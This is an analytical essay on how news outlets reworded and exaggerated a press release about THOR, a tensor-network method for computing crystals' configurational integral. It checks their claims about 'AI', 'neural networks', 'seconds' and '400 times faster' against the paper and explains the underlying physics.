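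That writer also looked beyond the release. The story reports that calculating tin's phase diagram took 5.8 core hours, against 2,560 for the conventional method, and neither version of the release has these numbers. The July manuscript has "about 5", so the more exact figure may come from the journal's version of the paper. It would also explain the laboratories' "more than 400 times faster", since 2,560 divided by 5.8 is 441, whereas dividing by 5 gives 512. The writer is less careful elsewhere, saying in one paragraph that THOR cuts weeks of supercomputer time to seconds and in another that it cuts them to hours.

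On 12 October, SciTechDaily published a version that stayed in circulation much longer, *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025). The byline is "University of New Mexico", and most of the text, including Petsev's remarks, comes from the university's version. But SciTechDaily reworded some sentences, making their claims stronger. Where the university wrote that the framework "addresses a longstanding challenge", SciTechDaily wrote that it "solves a major problem". It also replaced the mention of a "test problem" with a statement that Petsev realised the methods could solve the integral directly, "a task previously regarded as impossible in statistical mechanics". Because of the byline, a reader would take these changes for the university's own wording.

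Some SciTechDaily readers were sceptical. One asked how many century-old physics problems there were, since another seemed to be solved every week. A second reader commented that the method was specific to configurational integrals and "not a general purpose tool", a limit the article doesn't mention.

SciTechDaily's changes are distinctive enough to trace in other coverage. The Iranian news agency ANA reused its headline, *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem*, and its text on 17 October, five days after SciTechDaily published them. Inside Telecom's article also describes Petsev learning of Alexandrov's "new computational strategies" and realising what they could do. That wording is SciTechDaily's, not the university's, so the article probably dates from after 12 October.

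### Where "solved" met "in seconds"

The paper already had "solving" in its title and "within seconds" in its abstract. To mathematicians, solving an integral means working out its value, and a textbook exercise can be solved in this sense many times. The meaning changed when the thing being solved changed from integrals to a puzzle or a problem, because solving a hundred-year-old problem means settling a question that had been open until then.

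The story credited to Interesting Engineering made that change in September, with "solves" in the headline and "seconds" in the body. Its headline still credited a "US lab". In October, *AI Tensor Network Framework Solves 100-Year Physics Challenge in Materials Science* (2025), a post on the Quantum Server Networks blog, credited the AI framework instead. The post credits the science news site Phys.org and discloses that AI tools helped prepare it. It reported that the challenge "has finally been solved" and that the framework "computes results in seconds". It also promised new ways to probe quantum effects, although the configurational integral belongs to classical physics.

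Both expressions appear in one sentence of *AI Physics Framework Shatters Century-Old Statistical Barrier*, an article by ZORO on the website of a company that sells AI certificates. ZORO writes that THOR "solved a 100-year statistical puzzle, compressing weeks of compute into seconds". The article has no exact date, but in April 2026 the site listed it as six months old, so it dates from about October 2025.

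The earliest known headline to mention both AI and the problem's age is *How AI Just Solved a 100-Year Physics Problem in Seconds*, published in October on the blog eproductempire. The post draws on at least two earlier texts. It repeats SciTechDaily's phrase "a task previously regarded as impossible in statistical mechanics" word for word, so it was published after SciTechDaily's article of 12 October.

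The blog and ZORO also both predict that the framework "will likely integrate multi-fidelity simulations, combining first-principles and empirical models". ZORO calls THOR "the AI Physics Framework" throughout, while the blog uses that name only in this sentence. The blogger most likely copied from ZORO, although both could have taken the sentence from somewhere else.

A spurious detail seems to have taken the same route. ZORO, without citing a source, gives the running time as "seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU", a type of graphics processor used for AI, and the blog gives it as "in seconds on a single GPU". Neither the paper nor the release mentions a graphics processor, and Truong and colleagues measure their computing time in core hours. The blog's illustration adds a caption about "an AI's neural network" solving a glowing equation.

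Yet the blog describes THOR's limits more carefully than the laboratories did. Near the end, it says that the method works best for crystals with symmetries to exploit, and that glasses and liquids remain difficult. ZORO similarly warns about disordered and liquid systems. Both articles put these limits far below their headlines, where few readers would have reached them.

### The headline of March 2026

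Six months to the day after the Los Alamos release, ScienceDaily, which republishes research news from universities and laboratories, ran the story as *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds* (2026). It credited the University of New Mexico and cited the August 2025 paper, but its summary still calls THOR "a new AI framework". The summary also describes the system as using "tensor network mathematics and machine-learning models to solve the problem directly", which implies that the learned models help with the integration. In the paper, they supply only the energies, and only for argon.

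ScienceDaily could have written its headline without seeing the October blog. The laboratories' headline contains the phrase "a 100-year-old physics", and the release also contains "THOR AI" and "in seconds". Someone rewriting the university's text needed only to replace "cracks" with "solves" and "challenge" with "problem", and to leave out the tensor networks. The blogger wrote "100-Year", without "old". Two writers could easily have arrived at nearly the same headline separately, because almost all the words were in the release.

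Automated feeds then copied the ScienceDaily item to other sites. The number in ScienceDaily's link, 260315004344, looks like a date and time, 15 March 2026 at 00:43. One technology blog posted the headline and summary the same day, and another followed the next day with a link to ScienceDaily. A news aggregator stamped its copy 00:40 on 16 March and listed ScienceDaily as the source and "None" as the author. A space blog reposted the summary and credited ScienceDaily twice. A business software company took the ScienceDaily headline from Google News and surrounded it with advertisements for its own product.

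None of these copies adds any reporting, so they provide no independent support for the claim. The same is true of Lifeboat Foundation's *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds*, which repeats ScienceDaily's summary. The same blog also carries the story under the Los Alamos National Laboratory headline of September 2025, so a reader scrolling through it would see what look like two separate breakthroughs. The older post is missing the words "partial differential equations" from the middle of a sentence, perhaps because a program stripped out a link.

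On 19 March, the Machine Herald (2026) published a longer account under the byline of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. It explains tensor trains in more detail than ScienceDaily's summary does. The laboratories had written that simulations "often demand weeks of supercomputer time", and the Herald added that this was for "a single material under a single set of conditions". The reference calculation for tin, however, covered two crystal structures at 41 pressures and a range of temperatures in a total of 2,560 core hours.

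News outlets in several countries reported the story in January 2026, two months before ScienceDaily published its headline, so their writers must have worked from the laboratories' release or one of the autumn versions.

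## How outlets in Poland, Russia, Ukraine, Pakistan and elsewhere described THOR

Outlets in Poland, Russia, Ukraine and Pakistan supposedly covered THOR in January, but web searches in Polish, Russian, Ukrainian and English turned up no reports from any of the four countries. No search covered Urdu or individual Pakistani outlets. The reports may still exist, but it is unknown how they described THOR or which outlet supposedly called it a neural network.

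The known reports from early 2026 all date from 15 March or later that month. ScienceDaily published its item on the 15th, the Machine Herald published its article on the 19th, and Intelligibberish published *THOR AI Solves 100-Year-Old Physics Problem 400x Faster* (2026) on the 26th. An article by the Iranian agency ANA could be mistaken for a February report because its page shows "21 February 2026" just above the actual publication date, 17 October 2025. The upper date is probably the site's clock.

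Articles from before and after those months show more clearly how writers interpreted the laboratories' text. The latest is *THOR AI*, which aivancity, a French school of artificial intelligence, published on 20 April 2026 and also offers in English. The table compares it with two other full articles and the short summary that blogs and news feeds copied from ScienceDaily.

| | ANA | Inside Telecom | Copies of ScienceDaily's summary | aivancity |
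|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 October 2025 | none given | 15–16 March 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Headline | *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* | *AI Cracks Code that Stumped Physicists for 100 Years* | *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds* | *THOR AI: AI 400 times faster at solving century-old physics problems* (English version) |
| Source credited | Physical Review Materials | none | ScienceDaily | "a recent paper" from the two institutions |
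| Method | "tensor network algorithms" with "machine learning potentials" | "tensor train cross interpolation" | "tensor network mathematics and machine-learning models" | tensor networks with "machine learning mechanisms" |
| Time | seconds, against thousands of hours | seconds, against weeks | seconds, against weeks | seconds, against hours or days |
| Speed-up | "more than 400 times" | "almost 400 times", later "more than 400 times" | "hundreds of times" | "up to a factor of 400" |
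| Journal named | yes | no | no | no |
| Materials tested | copper, argon, tin | copper, argon, tin | none named | none named |
| Limits | none | none | none | several, in general terms |

Of the four, only ANA names the journal, but its attribution is misleading. It writes "the journal Physical Review Materials reported" in a sentence about solving "a major problem", a phrase from SciTechDaily. A reader in Tehran would reasonably mistake a science website's rewording of a press release for a physics journal's judgement. In the same sentence, ANA writes that the problem has challenged physicists "for decades", though it describes the problem as a century old in the headline.

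aivancity looks better sourced than it is. Its article has four numbered references, including one to Nature for the claim that over 30 percent of discoveries in computational physics now combine simulation with machine learning. But the reference gives only a general title and the year 2023, and its link leads to the journal's front page. The other three, to McKinsey, the US Department of Energy and the European Commission, lead to front pages too. None of the four concerns THOR, and the article gives no reference for the THOR paper itself.

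### What the integral describes

Several writers mistook the configurational integral for a law about forces. *US lab solves 100-year-old physics puzzle by cracking curse of dimensionality* calls it "the core equation that describes how particles interact inside materials", and Inside Telecom describes it in almost the same way. The interatomic potential describes how particles interact, and the integral uses it to add up the consequences of those interactions over every arrangement of the atoms.

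The mistake probably comes from a remark in the release by Boian Alexandrov, who led the project, that the integral "captures particle interactions". The remark is true in the sense that Z depends on those interactions, but it is easy to misread. ANA printed it in full and wrote above it that an AI now computes "once-impossible physics equations". ANA may have used the plural because the release mentions partial differential equations.

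ZORO came closer, writing that the integral "measures a crystal's free energy", although it also yields the energy and the pressure.

aivancity gives the best explanation of the four articles in the table. It describes the integral as a sum over all the possible states of a system, from which physicists deduce its large-scale properties, and traces it to Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs in the 19th century. A reader of the other three would not learn who had posed the problem.

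However, aivancity then gets the numbers wrong. It says that the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of atoms, and that a few dozen atoms already mean thousands of dimensions. Each atom adds only three coordinates, so 36 atoms have 108, and even the 256-atom block in the paper's reference simulations has only 768. The number of grid points needed to cover all those coordinates does grow exponentially.

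In a related error, aivancity writes that traditional simulations "seek to exhaustively explore all possible configurations". That would be impossible in practice, and the reference simulation for copper passed through only about 20,000 arrangements.

### Tensor networks, machine learning and one neural network

Most of the writers kept the term "tensor network", including some who were otherwise careless. Intelligibberish put it in the line under its headline. Inside Telecom left it out but kept the more technical "tensor train cross interpolation", which it fairly described for a general reader as breaking a huge cube of data into smaller, manageable components.

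The only known use of "neural network" for THOR in this coverage is in an English picture caption. In October 2025 the blog eproductempire described a picture as showing "an AI's neural network" at work on a glowing equation. The article itself attributes THOR's results to "tensor network algorithms", so the caption seems to describe a conventional image of AI, and the blogger may not have meant it as a statement about the method. Nothing connects the caption to the unidentified outlet.

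The writers differ more over machine learning, which the paper uses only to supply the energies for argon. ANA is nearly right in reporting that the researchers combined tensor networks with "machine learning potentials", but it adds that these potentials represent "interatomic forces and atomic motion". Forces follow from a potential, but atomic motion is not part of it.

aivancity gives machine learning a much larger part. It writes that THOR combines tensor networks with "machine learning mechanisms capable of identifying recurring structures and natural symmetries". No such component exists, because the researchers know a crystal's symmetries from its structure before the calculation begins.

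aivancity may have reached its version by joining two true statements, that the method exploits symmetry and that it works with machine-learned potentials. ScienceDaily's summary, published five weeks earlier, would have encouraged this, since it has tensor networks and "machine-learning models" solving the problem together. But aivancity does not cite ScienceDaily, and a writer could make the same mistake from the laboratories' text alone.

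aivancity also writes that tensor networks capture "essential correlations" between variables. This is a good description of tensor networks in general, and of THOR's calculation for argon at rank two. It does not fit copper and tin, where rank one succeeded while leaving the correlations out.

Inside Telecom also applies the AI label to the methods that THOR is supposed to replace. It describes molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo as "physics-informed machine learning techniques", a term for models trained on data with physical laws built into them, but neither method requires training. It also says the older methods "still relied on human calculations", although Metropolis and colleagues were already using a computer for theirs in 1953.

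This matters for the rest of Inside Telecom's article, most of which is about whether science still needs human understanding. The outlet refers to "inexplicably accurate answers" and says the achievement has set off a conflict, but names nobody involved. It also asks what happens if THOR can "derive equations humans never wrote". THOR produces a value for Z, and people wrote down the equation for Z long ago. The rank-one formula fits on one line, and a student could check it by hand for two atoms joined by springs.

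aivancity has a milder form of the same worry. It lists "partial interpretability" among THOR's constraints and explains that understanding of the model's internal mechanisms is still limited. This is a common and reasonable complaint about neural networks, whose millions of weights have no individual meaning that anyone can easily read off. In THOR it could apply to HIP-NN, the neural network that supplied argon's energies. It does not apply to the tensor train, or to anything in the calculations for copper and tin, which used formulas for the energy. aivancity never calls THOR a neural network, but this warning suits one better than it suits THOR.

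ZORO took the opposite view of what kind of AI THOR was, writing that AI breakthroughs "no longer stop at pattern recognition" and citing THOR as the evidence. It noticed that the method does something other than find patterns in data, and concluded that AI had acquired a new ability, without considering that the "AI" label might need explaining instead.

### Four hundred times faster than what

The writers agree on a speedup of around 400 times, but not on whether that is a minimum or a maximum. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote "more than 400 times faster", which makes it a minimum, while aivancity wrote "up to", which makes it a maximum. Inside Telecom has "almost 400" near the top of its article and "more than 400" further down. The copies of ScienceDaily's summary say only "hundreds of times faster".

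The paper reports how much computation was needed for only one pair of calculations, those of the line between the two forms of tin, so 400 is not the bottom or top of a range, or an average over several materials. For copper and argon, the published comparison with simulation is about accuracy.

Articles also differ on what THOR is faster than. The release compares it with the laboratory's simulations. Inside Telecom compared it with "traditional supercomputers", which turns a comparison of methods into one of machines. Both tin calculations were measured in core hours, a unit of ordinary processor time. The speedup came from needing far fewer energy calculations, and would be much the same on a laptop or a supercomputer. aivancity compared THOR with "the best current methods", but Truong and colleagues timed their method against only one program, Calphy.

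Estimates of how long the older methods take range from hours to thousands of years. aivancity wrote "hours, or even days". ANA and ScienceDaily reported weeks, which Inside Telecom raised to "weeks or months". eproductempire wrote that THOR needs "seconds, not millennia". The figure of millennia seems to come from the full grid.

The most cautious of these accounts is also the closest to the paper. The reference calculation for tin took 2,560 core hours, or about 26 hours on 100 processor cores. Intelligibberish wrote of "thousands of supercomputer hours", which a reader would probably take to mean a whole supercomputer running for months. A machine with 10,000 cores, which is modest for a supercomputer, could do this calculation in about 15 minutes if the work divided evenly among them.

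Intelligibberish also wrote "400x Faster" in its headline and claimed in its first paragraph that thousands of hours become seconds. The two claims cannot describe the same calculation, because cutting even 1,000 hours to one minute would require a method 60,000 times faster.

### Accuracy, materials and limits

Where Truong and colleagues reported "excellent" or "close" agreement with simulation, Inside Telecom wrote of "identical" results.

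aivancity went further and wrote that THOR's accuracy is comparable to that of simulations "and in some cases, even higher". The tests in the paper could not have shown this. They use the simulations as the standard, so any difference between the two counts against the tensor train, and a perfect score would be a tie. Showing that THOR is the more accurate would take a third result, better than both, such as a model crystal of springs for which a formula gives Z exactly. The claim may derive from Dimiter Petsev's remark that tensor networks offer "a new standard of accuracy", which aivancity does not quote.

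Two of the autumn writers made even stronger claims. eproductempire promised "exact answers" in place of "educated guesses", and ZORO wrote that THOR supplies "exact thermodynamic values". ZORO had just defined the integral through free energy, the quantity that the rank-one approximation degrades most.

Outlets also differed in how they described the materials. ANA kept the release's statement that the argon was "in crystalline state". Inside Telecom dropped it and wrote that THOR analyses particles in "metals and gases", with argon as its example of a gas. The argon in the paper was solid, and the method would fail for a gas because its atoms have no lattice sites. The summary that the feeds copied from ScienceDaily omits the word "crystal" and describes a new way to calculate the behaviour of atoms "inside materials", which a reader could take to include glass, water or plastic.

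aivancity deserves credit for listing limits, because ANA, Inside Telecom and the copied summary mention none. One is that THOR's validity depends on the models used in the preceding steps. This is correct and important, above all for the interatomic potential. Another is that the method needs adapting to different types of material, which is also correct, though too vague to tell a reader which types.

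aivancity's call for validation is only half right. It writes that researchers must compare THOR's results with experiments or benchmark simulations, as though this still lay ahead. Truong and colleagues had already compared all three materials with simulations. Comparison with experiment is a separate matter, and would test the interatomic potential at least as much as the method of integration.

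The release omits the requirement that all the atoms be of one kind, as do aivancity, ANA and Inside Telecom. The omission matters in aivancity's article, which names the design of "new alloys" as the first application in materials science, followed by materials for batteries and reactors. The 2025 paper does not cover alloys, which contain at least two elements, or most battery materials, which are compounds.

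## Whether THOR is AI, and whether it is a neural network

A neural network appears in one clearly defined place in the THOR paper. Whether the method as a whole is AI depends on how broadly one uses the term.

### The neural network in the argon test

Truong and colleagues tested three materials. They calculated the energies for argon with a neural network, HIP-NN (Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network), and the energies for copper and tin with formulas.

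HIP-NN takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their total energy. Each atom has a list of numbers, called features, that comes to describe its surroundings. In an interaction layer, the program updates each atom's list using the lists of its neighbours, with weights that depend on the distance between them. In an atomic layer, it processes each atom's list separately. The program then calculates each atom's contribution to the energy and adds up the contributions. The argon model has 60 features per atom, two interaction layers and three atomic layers. Each interaction layer covers neighbours within 5.5 ångströms (0.55 nanometres), so after two of them an atom's contribution can depend on atoms up to 11 ångströms away.

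The network learned from 425 quantum chemistry calculations made with MP2, a standard approximation that accounts for how electrons avoid one another. This matters for argon because the weak attraction between its atoms comes entirely from such correlated motion.

Truong and colleagues chose the 425 arrangements by active learning, which uses the current model to help choose which examples to compute next. They trained eight versions of HIP-NN and used them to simulate clusters of up to 40 argon atoms. The eight versions predicted similar forces where they had enough training data. When the standard deviation of their predictions exceeded 0.25 electronvolts per ångström, the simulation stopped because the existing data covered that arrangement poorly. The researchers could then fill the gap with new quantum-chemical calculations. After 20 rounds, they trained the final model, holding back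 a fifth of the data for validation and testing.

The training clusters differ from the crystals in the test. A weak force held each cluster within a sphere of radius 7 ångströms. Forty atoms spread evenly through that sphere would have about 36 cubic ångströms each, roughly as much as in ordinary solid argon, whereas atoms in the compressed crystals have about 20. Each atom in those crystals also has 42 neighbours within the network's range, more than a 40-atom cluster can provide. Collisions in the training simulations may have supplied enough examples of atoms at close range, but the network could still be inaccurate for real argon at these pressures. Such inaccuracy would not affect the test of THOR, because the molecular dynamics runs for argon used the same network.

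For the same reason, HIP-NN cannot explain any advantage in speed. Both methods benefit from any time it saves compared with quantum chemistry. The only published comparison of the computation required, for tin, did not involve a neural network.

In its 2025 release, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that the framework "was integrated with machine learning potentials", but did not mention that this applied to only one of the three materials. The learned potential is an optional input, and the calculations for copper and tin did not use one, but a reader of the release could easily take it for a part of THOR.

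### Why Los Alamos calls the method AI

The subheading of Los Alamos's May 2024 announcement of the neutron method had already credited "artificial intelligence methods" with solving gigantic partial differential equations. The laboratory said the researchers compressed terabytes of neutron-flow data to megabytes on a standard desktop computer, and used far less time and memory than its established program. As with the configurational integral, the equations were known in advance, and the laboratory describes no training data or trained model.

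The AI label also affects how the laboratory categorizes its news. Its website now lists "Super Intelligence" as a related topic for the THOR release. This is one of the site's general headings, alongside "Computing", "Space" and "Weapons", and probably covers anything to do with AI.

Tensor methods and machine learning share much of their mathematics, which is a better argument for calling THOR AI than the laboratory's filing system. For example, a table might record how often each word occurs in each of 10,000 documents. Splitting it into two smaller tables, one linking documents to topics and the other linking topics to words, can reveal what the documents are about without anyone having labelled them. This is a standard form of unsupervised machine learning, and SmartTensors, the group's earlier software, sorts texts this way. Engineers also use tensor decompositions to shrink the tables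 of weights inside neural networks. Truong and colleagues cite a survey in the journal Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning as their general reference on tensor networks.

However, the two uses of the mathematics have different aims. With the documents, the aim is to find the smaller tables, which reveal topics nobody knew beforehand. In THOR, the large table contains values of a function the researchers already know, exp(−U/kT), and the smaller tables are only a way to add those values up. Calling both procedures machine learning classifies them by technique, which is reasonable among specialists but likely to mislead newspaper readers.

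Another argument for the label is that standard TT-cross samples adaptively, using the table entries it has already looked up to select which rows and columns to examine next. This resembles the active learning that produced the argon data, where earlier results also determined which calculations to run.

But adaptive sampling is common in ordinary numerical work. A textbook routine for integrating a function of one variable may add grid points wherever the function changes quickly. The Monte Carlo method of 1953 also accepted or rejected each move by comparing energies the computer had just calculated. If adapting to earlier results were enough to make a program AI, the 1953 program that simulated discs on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos would also be AI.

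The argument is weaker still for THOR, because Truong and colleagues replaced the adaptive search with pivots fixed in advance. The list of entries to look up is complete before the program calculates any of them, so the version that produced the results lacks the feature of TT-cross that most resembles learning.

### An algorithm from numerical linear algebra

TT-cross came from numerical linear algebra, not AI research. Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov introduced it in *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* (2010), in Linear Algebra and its Applications. Physicists had long used the same chain of small tables under the name matrix product states, and specialists in numerical linear algebra later rediscovered it as the tensor train.

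The algorithm extends the reconstruction of a matrix from a few rows and columns to tables with many indices. In *Black box cross approximation for multidimensional arrays*, a post about the paper, Oseledets explains what was new. Grasedyck, Espig and Hackbusch could already rebuild a table with many indices from a few lines of its entries, but their method needed minimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting numbers to reduce an error. It might not find a table's exact compact form even when one existed.

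Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov replaced the minimisation with a formula that recovers such a table exactly from on the order of dnr² entries (for d indices, n values per index and rank r). For the block of 256 copper atoms with 100 grid points per coordinate, that is about 77,000 entries at rank one and 307,000 at rank two, before symmetry reduces the work. Oseledets reports successful examples on integrals with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

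Training a neural network is also a minimisation, so TT-cross would have had its best claim to be machine learning if it had used one. It uses standard matrix algebra instead. In the talk abstract *TT-Decomposition of Tensors with Application to High-Dimensional Problems and Data Compression*, Oseledets lists among the advantages of a tensor train that "standard tools" can compute it. He names QR and SVD, two textbook ways of splitting a matrix into simpler factors.

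Truong and colleagues have to choose some settings for THOR: the range and spacing of the grid, the distance between the two pivots, and the steps in temperature and volume. But THOR uses no data set, and a calculation for copper doesn't make a later one for tin faster or more accurate. A trained model, by contrast, stores what it has learned in its weights and applies it to new cases, as HIP-NN does when it gives the energy of an argon crystal after training on clusters.

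Truong and colleagues use the term "machine learning" only for the potentials, and so seem to describe the method more accurately than the laboratory does. THOR's integration step is a numerical method that counts as AI only under a definition wide enough to include much of scientific computing. Other parts of the THOR Project, which Los Alamos has made available on GitHub, may use machine learning more directly, but the headlines were about the integral.

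The distinction affects how to judge a result. The first thing to check with a neural network is whether its training data resemble the new case, whereas with a tensor train it is whether the rank is high enough. Both checks apply to the argon calculation, but only the rank check applies to copper and tin, because those calculations have no training set.

### "Neural network" as an everyday word for AI

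The report supposedly called THOR a neural network, perhaps more because Russian has a short, popular word for the term, *neiroset*, than because of any belief about the method. The State Institute of Russian Language chose *neiroset* as its word of the year for 2023. Kazan Federal University's *State Institute of Russian Language names words of the year* reports that "AI" and "ChatGPT" were the leading terms in Russian searches. Linguists objected that "ChatGPT" is not written in Cyrillic and so could not strictly be a Russian word of the year, and *neiroset* was a compromise.

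Better evidence about journalism comes from Severskaya and Turkina's *Artificial Intelligence in Modern Media Discourse* (2024). They analysed newspaper and other journalistic texts in the Russian National Corpus, a large searchable collection of Russian texts, and found that the Russian for "artificial intelligence" has several synonyms of equal standing. Those for AI as a working system include *neiroset*, "thinking machine", "robot" and "chatbot". Leading Russian media published an average of 1,250 to 1,500 news items about AI every month in 2023, so writers had plenty of reason to vary their words.

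Calling an AI system a neural network can still be accurate, since most of the systems that journalists now call AI are neural networks. In September 2026 the Russian news site Yuzhny Federalny used both terms in one headline, *AI against the equations of the 19th century: neural network overturned the physics of fluids in 88 hours*. The story was about an internal OpenAI system, which is very probably a neural network. Severskaya and Turkina show that writers use the two terms interchangeably, but they do not check whether the systems in their texts were neural networks, so their study does not measure how often this leads to mistakes.

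A clearer case of loose use comes from a scholar. In *Artificial intelligence as a media persona*, Konyaeva (2025) studies what she calls neural-network models in Russian media, including a chatbot run by St Petersburg's tariff committee. By her own description, the chatbot recognises certain keywords and returns stored answers, so a user who types "heating" gets the price per unit of heat. A program can do this with a simple list and no neural network. If a linguist who specialises in the language of AI uses the term this broadly, a reporter on a deadline might well do the same.

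There is less evidence for Ukrainian. InternetUA's *AI helped settle a scientific dispute that had lasted more than 10 years* (2026) uses the Ukrainian abbreviation for AI in its headline and later credits a hint from the "neural network". The system was Anthropic's language model Claude, which is a neural network, so the article shows only that the two terms can be interchangeable in Ukrainian too.

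A Russian writer who read "THOR AI" in the laboratories' announcement could therefore have written *neiroset* just to avoid repeating "AI". This is plausible but unconfirmed, because no known Russian or Ukrainian report on THOR contains the word *neiroset*.

### A physics problem that a language model did solve

The InternetUA article is about a result that fits the phrase "AI solved" much better than THOR does. In June 2026, three months after ScienceDaily's headline about THOR, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) published *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, and they credit the proof largely to Claude.

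Jamming is the sudden change in which a crowded, disordered collection of particles becomes rigid. In 2014, Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues described it with a theory of hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Two numbers in that theory, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, added up to 1 as precisely as anyone could calculate, but the group could not prove that the sum was exactly 1.

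Twelve years later, Parisi and Zamponi gave the problem to Claude. They first had it study the equations numerically and write a program to check the sum to high precision. They asked for a proof only at the end of the 40-prompt conversation. They write that one version, Opus 4.7, "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us".

The main step is short. The theory contains a function f(t) that falls from 1 to 0 and a positive function p₁(t) that comes from a probability. The proof multiplies the equation for p₁ by f(1 − f) and integrates, which after some cancellation gives

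c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

Here c is a third number from the theory, and D, N and K are integrals containing f and p₁. The 2014 theory already included the condition D = 2N, which means that a jammed packing is only just stable, so the left side is zero. K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f), which is positive as long as f stays between 0 and 1, so a + b must equal 1. Most of the remaining work is proving that f stays in that range.

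The two physicists posed the question, found inconsistencies in an early version of the proof, which the model then corrected, and edited the text. The proof also takes parts of the 2014 theory as given. But Zamponi told Physics World in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (2026) that the "core intuition" came from the AI. The group had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a hidden symmetry, and had missed a much simpler route. He and Parisi published their conversations with Claude with the paper, so others can check what the model contributed.

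People supplied the ideas behind THOR, from the choice of pivots to the proof of the rank-one formula. The computer then evaluated energies and added up numbers, as computers have done for physicists since the 1950s.

The headlines give almost the opposite impression. In the headline of Skuse's Live Science article (2026) about the jamming proof, physicists solve the problem with Claude as their tool, although Claude found the proof. ScienceDaily's headline has "THOR AI" solving the problem and mentions no people. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (November 2026) uses the same construction as ScienceDaily, but for a language model that had worked on questions about quantum gravity. A reader who comes across the older THOR headline after seeing such news will probably imagine a machine that reasoned its way to an answer.

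## Whether a century-old problem was solved in seconds

Truong and colleagues claim seconds in their abstract, and some of the calculations in the THOR paper probably were that fast, but the one behind the figure of 400, a phase diagram of tin, took about 5 core hours. The simulations took 2,560 core hours, 512 times as many. On a single processor core, the tensor-train calculation would take about five hours and the simulations about three and a half months. To finish the tensor-train calculation in one minute, a computer would have to divide it evenly among 300 cores.

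### What took seconds

The two figures are compatible if "seconds" refers to a single value of the integral. The tin diagram requires many values, for two crystal structures at 21 temperatures and a range of pressures. If Truong and colleagues used the same 41 pressures as in the simulations, they computed 1,722 combinations, and 5 core hours is about 10 seconds for each. This is only an estimate, because the manuscript does not give the number of pressures for the tensor-train calculations or make clear whether the 5 hours include the simulations that prepared the starting crystals.

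Truong and colleagues publish no times for copper and argon, but the number of energies to calculate gives a rough idea. For copper, a rank-one calculation needs 100. The computer uses the temperature only afterwards, to turn each energy into a Boltzmann factor, so the same 100 energies can give a whole curve of energy against temperature. Another 100 at a slightly different volume give the pressure. With a fast formula for U, a computer can easily calculate 200 energies for a few hundred atoms in seconds.

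The copper simulations were probably quick too. Alexandrov and Petsev report that 120,000 steps of molecular dynamics for 250 atoms of a nickel-aluminium alloy, with a comparable formula for the energy, took 26 seconds on a workstation. The reference runs for copper had about as many atoms and only 20,000 steps, so at that rate each would have taken 4 or 5 seconds. THOR may therefore be no faster than simulation for calculating one energy or pressure of copper. The speedup for argon could have been larger, because a neural-network potential is much slower to evaluate than a simple formula.

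Los Alamos National Laboratory combined figures that cannot all describe one calculation. A method 400 times faster than one that takes 1,000 hours would take two and a half hours, and a method 400 times faster than one that takes a week would take 25 minutes. If a 10-second calculation is 400 times faster than another method, the other method takes only a little more than an hour. The hours and the factor of 400 come from the tin diagram, "seconds" fits single values of the integral, and "weeks of supercomputer time" fits none of the three tests.

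The ratio for tin also depends on how long Truong and colleagues ran the simulations. Each of the 82 temperature sweeps took about 31 core hours. The simulated free energies have statistical noise, and halving it takes four times as much computing. The tensor train has no such noise, but it has an error from its low rank, which running it longer does not reduce.

### What physicists could already calculate

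The headlines are about right on the age of the integral itself. Truong and colleagues credit the partition function, which contains the integral, to Josiah Willard Gibbs, whose book on statistical mechanics appeared in 1902. Summing over a full grid is indeed difficult.

But the configurational integral of copper at a given density and temperature is a number, so it was never an open question that a proof could close, as the jamming identity was before Parisi and Zamponi proved it with Claude. Physicists want to know how precisely they can calculate the integral and how much computation that takes, and for crystals they have had good answers for decades.

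The simplest is the harmonic approximation, which treats the crystal as a set of atoms joined by springs. Close to the perfect lattice, the energy is nearly a quadratic function of the atoms' displacements. A change of coordinates then turns the coupled vibrations into independent ones, the normal modes, in each of which many atoms move together. If mode k has stiffness λ_k, the integral is

Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × √(2πkT/λ₁) × √(2πkT/λ₂) × …

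with U₀ the energy of the perfect crystal. This formula keeps the springlike coupling that rank one discards. In the two-coordinate illustration, the modes have stiffnesses a + c and a − c, and the product gives the exact Z. It is also fast. Alexandrov and Petsev put the step that finds the modes of their nickel-aluminium crystal at less than a tenth of a second.

The harmonic approximation gets worse as the temperature rises, because atoms move far enough from their sites that the forces on them stop behaving like springs. The self-consistent harmonic approximation, which Alexandrov and Petsev trace to D. J. Hooton in 1955 and N. R. Werthamer in 1970, corrects part of this error. It sets each spring's stiffness to its average over the atoms' thermal motion. Because the stiffness and the motion depend on each other, the computer starts with an estimate of the stiffness, calculates the motion,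 averages the stiffness over that motion and repeats until the stiffness stops changing. A theorem called the Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality guarantees that the resulting free energy is never lower than the true one.

Truong and colleagues mention neither of the harmonic methods in their account of existing approaches. The omission is notable because these are the obvious alternatives for a quick approximate treatment of a crystal.

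For an answer without these approximations, physicists have had the method of Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd since 1984. It is an earlier form of the thermodynamic integration that Menon and colleagues automated:

F = F_E + ∫₀¹ ⟨U − U_E⟩_λ dλ

Here E marks the imaginary crystal of separate springs, known as an Einstein crystal, and λ runs from 0 for that crystal to 1 for the real one. The angle brackets stand for an average over a simulation at a fixed λ. Simulations at six to ten values of λ are usually enough.

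The remaining errors come from statistical noise, the limited number of atoms and the limited number of λ values, and more computing reduces all of them. Frenkel and Ladd used the method to compare two ways of packing hard spheres, which is the same kind of comparison as that between the two forms of tin. So since the 1980s, anyone with enough computing time has been able to calculate the free energy of a crystal, and with it ln Z.

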